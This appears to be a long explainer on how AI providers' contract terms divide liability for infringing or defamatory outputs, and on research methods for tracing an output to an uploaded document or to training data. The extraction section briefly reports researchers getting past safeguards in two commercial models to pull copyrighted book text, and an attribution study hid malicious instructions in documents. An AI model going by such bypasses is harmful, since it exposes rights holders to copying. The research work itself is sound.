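The contracts are less clear about retrieved documents than about uploads. Google Cloud's list of indemnified services includes several search features, among them one that bases answers on Google Search results, so a customer has a good argument that Google must cover an answer that copies a retrieved article.

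OpenAI excludes infringing output that comes from a "Third Party Offering", meaning products, services or content that other companies offer through OpenAI's service. A connected news database probably fits that description, but it is less clear that an ordinary web page found by OpenAI's own search tool does. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its service with content it didn't provide. If Anthropic's search tool fetched the article, the customer can argue that Anthropic provided it, and Anthropic can reply that the magazine did.

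The answer is simpler when the deployer, here the software firm behind the vetting tool, runs the search. The firm might find an article and send it to Anthropic's model with the consultant's question. Anthropic defines inputs as whatever a customer or the customer's users submit, so the article counts as an input even though the consultant never saw it. The firm has promised Anthropic that it had the right to send the article.

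The firm makes the same promise about every file its users upload, so it would be wise to get a matching warranty from the consultancy. The consultancy should ask the firm for an indemnity, because Anthropic promises to protect its customer and that customer's staff, but not the customer's clients.

### Personal accounts

If an employee does the same work in a personal account, the consultancy will probably have no indemnity. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January and apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The user warrants the right to provide inputs and owns the outputs, much as a business customer does. But OpenAI doesn't promise to cover infringement claims against the user, and it limits its liability to the previous 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Users that are businesses must indemnify OpenAI.

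Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, require individuals to indemnify Anthropic for losses connected with their use of the service or its outputs. The terms limit the damages Anthropic owes to the greater of six months' fees and $100. The limit on damages in Anthropic's business terms doesn't apply to the indemnities.

OpenAI's consumer terms also forbid using output about a person for any purpose that could have a "legal or material impact" on them, and list credit, employment and insurance decisions among the examples. A consultant who relied on what a personal ChatGPT account generated about a supplier's director when deciding whether to recommend the supplier may have broken this rule. The director can't enforce OpenAI's contract, but could use the rule as evidence that the consultant had been warned.

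Paying for a business product doesn't always entitle a customer to indemnity. Google's output indemnity excludes free-tier use and use paid for with credits, according to Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. OpenAI's indemnity excludes preview and beta features.

### Dividing a $400,000 claim

Suppose a publisher wins $400,000 from the consultancy over passages in a report for a client. The consultancy wrote the report with an AI assistant under a business contract that covers output. An expert finds that 30% of the copied passages match a file an employee uploaded, and the other 70% match only published text the model was trained on.

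Anthropic's exclusion for inputs applies "to the extent" that the claim arises from them, so an arbitrator can divide the loss. If every passage is worth the same, the consultancy bears 30%, or $120,000, and Anthropic bears the remaining $280,000.

The damages may not be the same for each passage. In the United States, a copyright owner can often choose statutory damages, which a court sets for each work rather than each passage. If the report copied four works, one of them from the uploaded file, and the court awarded the same amount for each, the consultancy's share would be 25%, or $100,000. Anthropic's terms contain no formula for choosing between these methods or for dividing the lawyers' fees.

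OpenAI's output indemnity is harder to apply in part. It "does not apply where" the customer had no right to use the input to generate the infringing output. Read literally, this exclusion could remove cover for an entire answer because of one unauthorised file, leaving the consultancy to pay the full $400,000. OpenAI could support this reading by pointing out that its main agreement uses the words "to the extent", which this exclusion omits.

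The consultancy would answer that the employee's file had nothing to do with 70% of the passages, and that the exclusion should apply only to passages that came from the file. That seems the fairer reading, especially if the two groups came from separate answers. But if they appeared in the same answer, OpenAI has a serious argument based on the wording.

Permission to use the file also matters more under OpenAI's terms. If the consultancy had a licence that allowed it to generate this output, OpenAI's exclusion for inputs wouldn't apply. Anthropic's would, because it covers even inputs the customer had the right to use. A subscription that lets employees read a study may not be enough under OpenAI's terms, because generating new copies is a different use.

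The same $400,000 could fall on the consultancy in these proportions:

| What happened | Consultancy's share under Anthropic's terms | Consultancy's share under OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| The employee had no right to use the file | $120,000 | $400,000 on a literal reading, $120,000 if the exclusion applies passage by passage |
| The consultancy had the right to use the file this way | $120,000 | Possibly nothing |
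| An employee switched off a copyright filter | $120,000, unless this broke the terms | $400,000 |
| The consultancy lightly edited all the passages | Probably $120,000 | $400,000 on a literal reading |

The last row is the most troubling for ordinary customers. OpenAI excludes output that the customer "modified, transformed, or used in combination with" other companies' products. Almost any consultant will paste a summary into a word processor and correct a few sentences. If those edits removed the cover, the indemnity would protect very few people who use AI to write. The consultancy could argue that a change should matter only if it helped to cause the infringement, but Anthropic states that limit much more clearly in its terms.

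These figures apply only if the consultancy didn't know the output was infringing and had no good reason to suspect it. If an employee asked the assistant to reproduce a chapter of a pirated study, the consultancy would probably lose its cover for that chapter under either contract.

### If nobody can establish the origin

The 30% figure is uncertain because, although the passages match the uploaded file, the model may also have learned them from published copies. If the consultancy could show that half of those passages would have appeared without the file, it could argue for a share of 15%, or $60,000.

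The consultancy is in a worse position if the employee has deleted both the chat and the file, and the provider has no copy. The publisher can still collect $400,000 from the consultancy, because the published report contains the copied passages, whatever their source. The consultancy then has to persuade the provider to pay, and neither OpenAI's May 2025 agreement nor Anthropic's terms specify who must prove the source.

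American courts generally require a policyholder to prove that a loss falls within an insurance policy, and the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies. An arbitrator might apply the same rule to an indemnity, even though it isn't an insurance policy. The consultancy would then need to show only that the publisher's claim concerned output from authorised use, and a provider that couldn't prove how much came from the customer's file would bear all $400,000. If the arbitrator instead required the consultancy to prove that no exclusion applied, the consultancy would bear all of it.

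The insurance approach seems to suit a dispute over training data better, because only the provider knows what it used to train the model. The consultancy's position on the upload is weaker because it once had the file and lost it. Anthropic can refuse to pay if a customer's failure to cooperate materially harms the defence, and it might argue that deleting the chat after the claim arrived had this effect. OpenAI's earlier business terms expressly required a customer seeking indemnity to preserve and share the relevant inputs and outputs.

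Courts often interpret an unclear clause against the company that wrote it. Anthropic's terms rule this out by treating neither side as the drafter, but OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has no such clause. Both companies send most contract disputes to private arbitration, so customers may wait a long time for a public ruling on these questions.

A business with enough bargaining power can avoid some of the uncertainty by negotiating. It could ask for an exclusion limited to passages that the provider proves came from an upload, and for access to the logs needed to check. OpenAI's standard terms aren't fixed, since the federal version of its agreement leaves out the customer's promise to indemnify OpenAI.

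### When the claim is about a false accusation

The indemnities from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft cover intellectual property claims, so none of them would protect the consultancy if the supplier's director sued it for defamation. The customer's promises to the provider are broader than these indemnities.

If the director sues Anthropic over a false fraud accusation that came from the uploaded report, Anthropic can demand that its business customer pay for the defence and any judgment, because the customer's indemnity covers any third-party claim related to its inputs. That clause is of little use to Anthropic if the model invented the accusation and the report didn't prompt it.

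The origin of an output matters much less under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement. The customer must indemnify OpenAI for claims related to inputs or outputs, so the clause could cover a claim over an accusation the model made up. In OpenAI's earlier terms, this part of the customer's indemnity covered only inputs.

OpenAI's promise to cover copyright claims over output conflicts with its demand that customers cover claims over their content, and the Service terms prevail if the documents conflict. OpenAI makes no such promise for defamation. A customer could still challenge OpenAI's demand, since courts in many US states require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence. OpenAI would have to argue that a general reference to customer content is clear enough.

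### People who never agreed to the terms

The director and the publisher aren't parties to the contract between the consultancy and the provider, so it can't reduce what the provider owes them. For example, a $100 limit in a user's terms doesn't limit the director's damages. The contract can only determine how the consultancy and the provider share the cost.

Outsiders generally can't benefit from the contract either. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement expressly gives third parties no rights. If the consultancy goes bankrupt before paying the publisher, the publisher can't simply sue to enforce OpenAI's promise to indemnify the consultancy. The publisher would need its own claim, such as one for direct copyright infringement.

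The director might have agreed to a provider's terms separately. Anyone with a personal ChatGPT account in the United States has agreed to arbitrate claims "arising out of or relating to" OpenAI's services, unless they opted out within 30 days. OpenAI could argue that this covers a defamation claim over a summary someone else requested. The director would reply that the dispute has nothing to do with their own account. American courts have disagreed about how far such broad clauses extend, so a lawyer should check whether the director has an account before filing the claim.

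### Breaking the terms to collect evidence

An investigator who opens an account to test the model agrees to the provider's terms, and may break them by running the tests. OpenAI's consumer terms prohibit extracting output automatically. Anthropic's prohibit scraping and most access by bots or scripts. A script that submits the consultant's request 50 times through a personal account would probably violate either set of terms.

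Breaching the terms doesn't necessarily make the evidence unusable, and it didn't lead the court to dismiss the publishers' claim in the Cohere case. The provider might sue the investigator for breach of contract, but it would struggle to show that 50 ordinary requests caused it a significant loss.

The more immediate risk is that the provider closes the account, so the investigator shouldn't run tests from the account that holds the original chat. Entering the requests by hand avoids the ban on automation. Business terms allow automated requests through the API, but those requests don't include the consumer app's hidden instructions.

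## Testing whether an answer came from the document or the weights

An outsider who reruns a request has to generate dozens of summaries and count how many contain the accusation. Someone who can read the model's probabilities can take the original sentence, "The director has a conviction for fraud", and calculate how likely the model was to write it with and without a passage of the report. Context attribution builds on this comparison to estimate how much each part of the context contributed to an answer. It works well if only the report contains the accusation, but if the model also learned the accusation in training, the passage that states it may get a score close to zero.

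### How context attribution scores a passage

The simplest method leaves out one passage at a time. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of passage $s_i$ as

$$\text{score}(s_i) = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

Here $R$ is the answer, $Q$ is the request, $C$ is the full set of passages and $C \setminus \{s_i\}$ is the same set without passage $s_i$. The score is high if the answer becomes much less likely without $s_i$. To score a single sentence of the answer, the researcher keeps everything before it fixed.

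Scoring a 200-sentence report by leaving out one sentence at a time takes 201 calculations. Liu and colleagues made this up to 300 times faster by reusing parts of earlier calculations, scoring whole paragraphs before individual sentences, and using a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores with a guarantee of accuracy.

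Like the rerun test, leaving out one passage at a time can fail if the accusation appears twice, for example in the report's main text and in a footnote. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, removes many sentences at once. Each sentence has an even chance of staying in, and the researcher measures the probability of the original statement, then repeats this with new random selections. A simple linear model then predicts the results:

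$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n$$

In this formula, $p$ is the probability of the statement, and $x_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stayed in and 0 if it didn't. The coefficient $a_i$ is the score of sentence $i$, and $b$ is a constant. The fitting procedure sets most coefficients to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random selections were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

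Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in documents, and ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time. The researchers warn that ContextCite's linear model may fit badly when many sentences contain the same information. A user can check the fit by holding out a few random selections of sentences and testing whether the linear model predicts their results.

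A sentence that follows from an earlier part of the answer can also mislead an investigator. If a summary says the director was born in 1990 and then gives an age of 34, the age may not depend on any passage, because the model could calculate it from the year it had just written. The investigator should therefore score the sentence where the accusation first appears.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a report, the method starts with no passages, adds them one at a time and records how much each raises the probability of the statement. It then averages over every possible order:

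$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(B_i \cup \{s_i\}) - v(B_i)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of passages, $B_i$ is the set of passages before $s_i$ in a given order, and $v$ is the probability of the statement given those passages. Suppose the main text and the footnote each raise the probability from 2% to 90% on their own, and together raise it no further. Whichever comes first gets all 88 percentage points. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 44, whereas leave-one-out would give both zero.

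Exact Shapley values are practical for only a few passages, because even twenty have more than a million possible combinations. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes this limit and adds that treating retrieved documents as independent is unrealistic, because pages found for the same question tend to overlap.

*MaxShapley* (2025) describes a faster way to divide credit among web pages. A language model splits the answer into key points, and the method scores how well each page supports each point. Because the method measures only support, a page that states the accusation could get credit even if it had no effect on the answer.

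### A supporting passage that scores near zero

Suppose the consultant's report has three passages. The first covers the director's legal history and states that the director has a fraud conviction. The second gives the director's full name and career, and the third describes the supplier's factories. The consultant gives the report to two models. Model A has never encountered the accusation, while model B learned it from an old newspaper article in its training data. These are invented probabilities that each model writes the sentence about the conviction:

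| Passages in the context | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 90% | 90% |
| Legal history removed | 3% | 88% |
| Career removed | 80% | 80% |
| Legal history and career removed | 1% | 78% |

The factory passage makes no difference to either model. The leave-one-out score of the legal history is 87 percentage points for model A but only 2 for model B. The career passage scores 10 for both. So for model B, the career passage, which never mentions the conviction, scores five times as high as the legal history, which states it, perhaps because the director's full name helps the model recall the newspaper article.

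Shapley values don't solve the problem. For model A, the legal history adds 79 points when added before the career passage and 87 when added after it, an average of 83. For model B, it adds 2 points in either order. A linear model fitted to every combination of passages gives the same figures.

The Shapley method could divide credit between the main text and the footnote because it tested the report with either one removed. It can't divide credit between the report and the weights this way, because every test uses the weights.

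The score of 2 is correct in that removing the passage from the report would have made little difference. But the score doesn't show that the passage was irrelevant or that the model ignored it. The factory passage, which has nothing to do with the accusation, scores almost the same.

The example also shows the risk of using a small model as a stand-in for a larger one. If model A were used in place of model B, the legal history would score 87 instead of 2, because model A, the smaller model, had never learned the accusation.

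### Four methods tested on passages of known origin

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested whether attribution scores can distinguish between passages a model has already learned and passages that are new to it. Because outsiders rarely know exactly what a model was trained on, they added the knowledge themselves by fine-tuning three open models (LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) on cybersecurity texts.

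On multiple-choice questions answered without any documents, the training raised LLaMA3-8B's score from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

Each of the 1,987 questions in the test came with six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts the researchers had held back. GPT-4o joined the passages into one continuous document, with markers showing where each part came from. Trinh and colleagues then applied ContextCite, AttriBoT (the faster leave-one-out method), TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM repeatedly halves a long text to find the influential parts, and TokenShapley compares the model's internal states for the answer with those for the passages.

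These methods score passages rather than label them as learned or new, so the researchers converted the scores into labels. Roughly, they treated a high-scoring passage as new, because the model's answer seemed to depend on it, and a low-scoring one as already in the weights. The best result was for TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B, where 52% of the labels were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. On the two smaller models, they also found that no other cut-off between high and low scores would have worked much better.

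The same methods can find useful passages when the model hasn't already learned the material. Before fine-tuning, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest helped Qwen3-32B as much as all six did. But fine-tuning changed the rankings considerably. Agreement between the rankings before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. A provider that updates its model could therefore get a different ranking for the same report and accusation.

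The labelling test was harsh in that Trinh and colleagues counted only questions that the original model got wrong and the fine-tuned model got right without any passages. The fine-tuned model may not have needed even the new passages for those questions, so both kinds of passage could have scored near zero. The result is good evidence that you can't tell from a low score whether a passage is in the weights, but it is weaker evidence about a report that contains an accusation the model has never learned.

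### Reading the model's internal states

Researchers can also examine a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes at each token as it writes. Brink and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from patterns in these numbers whether an answer came from a passage or from the weights.

The researchers first needed examples in which the answer could come from only one source. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether a model could supply a name, such as that of a person or place, without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so that the answer had to come from the weights. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so that the answer had to come from the passage. This produced between 24,000 and 27,500 examples for each of three models.

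The best probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.96. F1 combines two kinds of accuracy. Suppose 60 answers really came from a passage, and a probe gives that label to 50 answers, 45 of them correctly. Its precision is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and its recall is 45 out of 60, or 75%. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.75}{0.90 + 0.75} \approx 0.82$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for answers from the passage and for answers from the weights, so a probe can't get a high score by always choosing the more common source.

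Brink and colleagues checked whether the wording of the passages revealed the source. Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording helped a little, but the hidden states contained much more information about the source.

They also put the correct answer into a passage unrelated to the question. A simple linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's fell to 0.541, barely better than chance. The complex probe had apparently learned to detect when the words of the answer also appeared in the passage. That would be a serious weakness with the supplier report, which might mention the director and the word "fraud" in a paragraph about somebody else's conviction.

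The figure of 87.1% for questions that the models could answer from either source is also hard to interpret. The probe was trained only on examples with one possible source, so nobody knows whether its labels are right when there are two. The models may really use the passage more often, or the probe may favour that label. The probe also has no label for fabrication, so if a model invents the director's conviction, the probe will still attribute it to either the passage or the weights.

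Some evidence suggests that models use partly different processes to read a passage and to recall a fact. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) scrambled part of the hidden states in four layers of Qwen3-8B. This part has very little direct effect on the choice of the next word. On one set of questions, each with a passage that contained a false answer, the model favoured that answer in 88% of cases before the scrambling and 22% after. Its ability to recall facts without a passage barely changed.

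The effect was much smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where the share fell from 83% to 65%. Even so, a future method might use such a difference to tell the two sources apart when both would produce the same words. These experiments didn't test that case, because the model was given either a passage that contradicted what it had learned or no passage.

### Signs that a model has seen a passage before

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for signs in a model's hidden states that a passage had been in its training data. They used nine versions of open models, the largest with 32 billion weights, and 250 short Wikipedia passages for each. They treated the half from before March 2017 as training texts and the half from after February 2018 as unseen. They had each model write a continuation with and without the passage in its context, then measured how the hidden states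 differed.

The reported AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. AUC is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen training passage a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen passage, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUC of 0.95 means that the method ranks 19 out of 20 such pairs correctly. The share of individual passages it labels correctly can differ from 95%, because that also depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off score.

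Methods that used only the probability of the passage's text reached an AUC of no more than 0.60. The hidden states therefore differ between the two groups in a way that the text's probability barely reflects. Yu and colleagues matched passages by topic to check that the hidden-state method wasn't just detecting familiar subjects, and its AUC changed by less than 0.06 in the three models they checked.

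Training is a less certain explanation for the difference. The models came out in 2024, so their training data may well have included Wikipedia text from after February 2018. The supposed training passages were also all older, so the method may partly detect age, which matching by topic wouldn't rule out. On another collection of Wikipedia passages, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this drop to a difference in the sources of that collection's two groups of passages, but it could also mean that the method detects something other than training.

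They say their method doesn't prove where any single answer came from. A model can train on a passage and still draw its answer from the copy in its context. A positive result for the legal history in the supplier report would suggest that the accusation could have come from the weights, but it wouldn't show that it did.

### Why the studies don't contradict each other

A company could quote 0.96 to argue that researchers have solved the problem, and its opponent could quote 0.52 to argue that nobody can do better than guess. The two figures answer different questions:

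| Study | Possible sources of the answer | What the method had to identify | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brink and colleagues | Either the passage or the weights, never both | The source of the answer | Macro-F1 up to 0.96 |
| Trinh and colleagues | The weights, and possibly some passages | Which passages the model had trained on | At best 52% of labels correct |
| Yu and colleagues | The passage, and possibly the weights | Whether the passage was probably a training text | AUC of 0.71 to 0.95 |

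Trinh and colleagues tested attribution scores, not the probes that Brink and colleagues built. A probe might do better than 0.52 on the same passages, but it would need training for that task, because detecting which source a model used is different from detecting which passages it trained on.

None of the three studies tested the case that matters most to the director, in which the report and the weights both contain the accusation and the researcher knows which one the model used. Such a test is hard to build because removing the passage isn't enough. A researcher would have to follow the calculation inside the model, much as Anthropic did when it replaced Texas with California and the answer changed to Sacramento. There may also be no single source to find, because the report and the weights may both have contributed to the answer.

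### Larger models and real reports

The models in these tests were small and open, so the researchers could read their hidden states. With a closed commercial model, usually only the provider can do that. A probe also works for only one model. Brink and colleagues had to train a separate probe for each model they tested, and a provider that updates its model may have to train another. To test an old answer, the provider must still have the version of the model that produced it.

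Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on a model with 70 billion weights, and Liu and colleagues tested their own method on models with 70 and 72 billion. These experiments suggest that attribution scores can predict the effect of removing text from a larger model's context. They didn't test whether the scores can show if an answer came from the document or the weights.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested three commercial models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without access to their internal states. Each model received a sentence with a false answer, such as the wrong director of a film, followed by the question. Across 450 questions, the models repeated the false answer between 97.6% and 99.1% of the time.

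That result further weakens the test of changing the conviction date in the report, since these models would probably adopt the new date whether the original came from the report or the weights. The test would still be informative if a model kept writing the old date.

The result also depends on the instructions. In a smaller test with 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata told the same three models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The models gave the false answer only 6% to 12% of the time. Two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, still gave it 51% and 71% of the time. A vetting tool with hidden instructions to check documents against the model's own knowledge could therefore behave very differently from an ordinary chat app. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports that the apparent authority of a claim can matter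 too, so changing "a court found" to "a former colleague said" may change which source the model follows.

Jeripity Venkata's documents were single sentences, mostly about films, books and similar works. Without the documents, the three commercial models answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the false answers in the documents didn't contradict anything the models had learned correctly. But the models also followed the document at least 97% of the time on the best-known third of the subjects.

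A real summary is harder to test than any of these examples. It may run to several pages, and the accusation may be a garbled version of something in the report. Brink and colleagues note that their probe works less well when an answer doesn't centre on a clear name. None of the three studies of where answers come from tested a case where a model had turned a dropped investigation into a conviction.

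A sensible first step is to ask the same model about the director many times, without the report and with search off. If the accusation never appears, the report is probably its only source, and context attribution should work reasonably well. This check isn't conclusive, because a model may refuse to discuss a private person even if its weights contain information about them. But the director of a mid-sized supplier is much less likely than a celebrity to appear in the training data, so the hardest case may not arise.

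A deployer could also try to avoid the problem by choosing a model that has learned very few facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on anonymised text. One with 3 billion weights scored 3.8% on a set of factual questions without any documents, compared with 40.3% for an ordinary version. If a vetting tool used such a model, a true detail about the director in its summary would almost certainly have come from the report, but the model could still have made up a false one.

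## Tracing an output to the training data

If the fraud accusation or the three trade magazine paragraphs appear in neither the supplier report nor any page the assistant retrieved, the model may have learned them in training, or it may have invented the accusation. Researchers have four main ways to look for a link to the training data, each suited to a different question.

| Method | Question it answers | What the investigator needs |
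|---|---|---|
| Extraction test | Does the model continue this text if it sees the opening? | The text and access to the model |
| Text matching | Do the output's words appear in the training data? | A searchable copy of the training data |
| Influence functions | How would the output change without this training text? | The weights and the training text |
| Membership inference | Did the company train the model on this text? | Usually the probabilities the model gives the text |

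### Extraction tests

An extraction test splits a text in two, gives the model the opening and measures how much of the rest it produces. The standard version uses 50 tokens for each part, or roughly 37 words. Because a model's answers vary, a single try can easily miss a text that the model has memorised. If each independent try has a probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

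$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each try has a 1% chance of reproducing a text ($p = 0.01$), the chance that 100 tries ($n = 100$) reproduce it at least once is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. So 37% of investigators who tried 100 times would find nothing, and it takes about 300 tries to raise the chance of success to 95%. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) defines a text as extractable if the chance of reproducing it within a given number of tries is high enough, and the researcher chooses both the number of tries and the required chance.

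Anyone who can read the model's probabilities can calculate $p$ directly by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. Even if every token has a 90% chance, a 50-token continuation has only about a 0.5% chance.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several companies had used for training. Moving through each book ten characters at a time, it calculated the chance that a model would continue one 50-token passage with the next.

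Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 1% chance of reproducing each of the passages that together covered 91% of the first Harry Potter book, and at least a 50% chance for passages that covered 43%. The researchers then got the model to write out almost the whole book from its first few words. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta, the passages at those two thresholds covered 0.38% and 0.12% of the book.

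On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in Books3. A provider could accurately quote that average even if its model contained nearly all of *1984*, so a court needs a result for the particular work in dispute. A model has probably memorised little of the trade magazine's article, as with *Sandman Slim* and unlike Harry Potter, because few other websites will have copied it.

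Commercial models can also reproduce whole books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four of them a short opening and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered these shares of the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
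| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two models. They used different settings for each model and reported their best runs, so the table isn't a fair ranking. In most of their tests on eleven copyrighted books, they recovered 10% or less of the book. They ran the tests in August and September 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four.

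### How long a match has to be

A model can produce a sentence from its training data simply because the sentence is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. It tests 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended.

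When the continuation was 10 tokens long, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones. Since it couldn't have memorised the later passages, roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be due to chance. When the continuation was 50 tokens long, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and just one of the later ones, which contained text from the training data.

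An investigator can make the same comparison for a single article. Suppose $k$ of $N$ comparison articles score at least as high as the disputed one. The probability that an article the model never saw would rank this high is at most

$$\frac{1 + k}{N + 1}$$

If the model was not trained on the disputed article, the article has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than 99 articles that the magazine published after the model's training ended. The later articles must resemble the disputed one in length, format and style, and none may repeat older text. The publisher must also choose the disputed article before seeing the scores. If it tested 1,000 articles that the model had never seen, it should expect about ten to pass by chance.

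A test that fails to reproduce a text is weak evidence for the provider, because a different opening might bring the text out. Some memorised text is also practically impossible to retrieve. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 tries. The least likely passages would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ tries. Under the Munich court's reasoning in the OpenAI case, text this hard to retrieve might still count as a copy.

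Extraction tests are more useful to the magazine's publisher than to the director, because the magazine's article has fixed wording, while the accusation can be worded in many ways. If the director's lawyer finds an old newspaper article, a successful test would show that the weights contain its text, but not that the accusation in the summary came from it.

### Text matching

If the training data are open, an investigator can search them for wording from the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this across trillions of tokens. The system finds the longest stretches of the output that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them.

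A match shows that an output and a training document share text, but it doesn't prove that the document caused the output. Thousands of documents probably contain the words "has a conviction for fraud", and very few of them can be about the director. Even a long match with one newspaper doesn't identify that newspaper as the source, because other sites may have printed the same text or the model may have copied it from the user's document.

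A missing match doesn't rule out the training data either, since a model can reword what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, and every new name broke the match. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. Rewording an accusation would break a match in the same way.

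For a closed model, an outsider usually needs a court order to search the training data. In the New York Times case, the publishers' experts concluded that OpenAI had trained on 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works in dispute. OpenAI replies that there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the Times wants the judge to accept a match without a trial when at least 80% of an article's three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a sequence of 16 words.

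That is strong evidence that a company copied an article, and better than a statistical guess based on the model's behaviour. But a model can be trained on a book and have almost no retrievable text from it in the weights, as Llama's results for *Sandman Slim* show.

### Influence functions

The most direct way to find out whether an old newspaper article caused the accusation would be to train the model again without it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computing power, so researchers use influence functions to estimate what would happen:

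$$\Delta L(y) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(y)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $y$ is the output, $z$ is the training text and $n$ is the number of training texts. $L$ is the loss, which rises as a text becomes less likely. The gradient $\nabla L$ measures how a small change in each weight affects the loss. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the average loss over all the training texts curves as the weights change. If the result is positive, the output would be less likely without the training text.

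In a model with one weight and 1,000 training texts, if the two gradients are 3 and 4 and the curvature is 2, removing the text would raise the loss by $(3 \times 4)/(2 \times 1{,}000) = 0.006$. This would make the output about 0.6% less likely.

The formula calculates the effect of giving the text very slightly less importance in training, then assumes that removing it completely would have a proportional effect. It also assumes that training had settled at a point where small changes to the weights wouldn't reduce the loss, which is rarely true of a large model. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

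*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the real effects of changing the training data. It also describes an attempt to change models' behaviour by editing influential training texts, which worked reliably only with image models.

A high score can also mislead readers about why a text mattered. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier tests on large language models didn't check whether the highest-scoring texts had the property the researchers cared about. The newspaper article might score highly because it discusses company directors in the same formal style as the summary, whether or not it contains the accusation.

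As with context attribution, repetition makes the source harder to identify. If 200 websites carried the accusation, each would get a low score even if the model learned it from all of them together.

Different methods can also point to different training texts. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim and ignore negative results from the others. An expert witness should therefore name the method before running it and disclose every result. On present evidence, influence scores may help a lawyer decide which articles to read first, but they are too unreliable to prove that one of those articles caused the accusation.

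### Membership inference

Membership inference is a method of looking for signs that a company trained its model on a particular text. One such sign is that the model assigns an unusually high probability to the text's exact wording. The method can work even if the model would never reproduce the text.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should judge methods for identifying training texts by how many they find while wrongly flagging no more than about 0.1% of other texts. Most earlier methods did poorly by that standard, although their average accuracy could look respectable.

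Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, and the provider trained its model on 1,000 of them. A method that detects 20% of the articles used in training and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 200 articles correctly and 90 incorrectly, so 31% of its accusations are false. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to limit that share, but notes that this is very hard because the underlying distribution is usually unknown.

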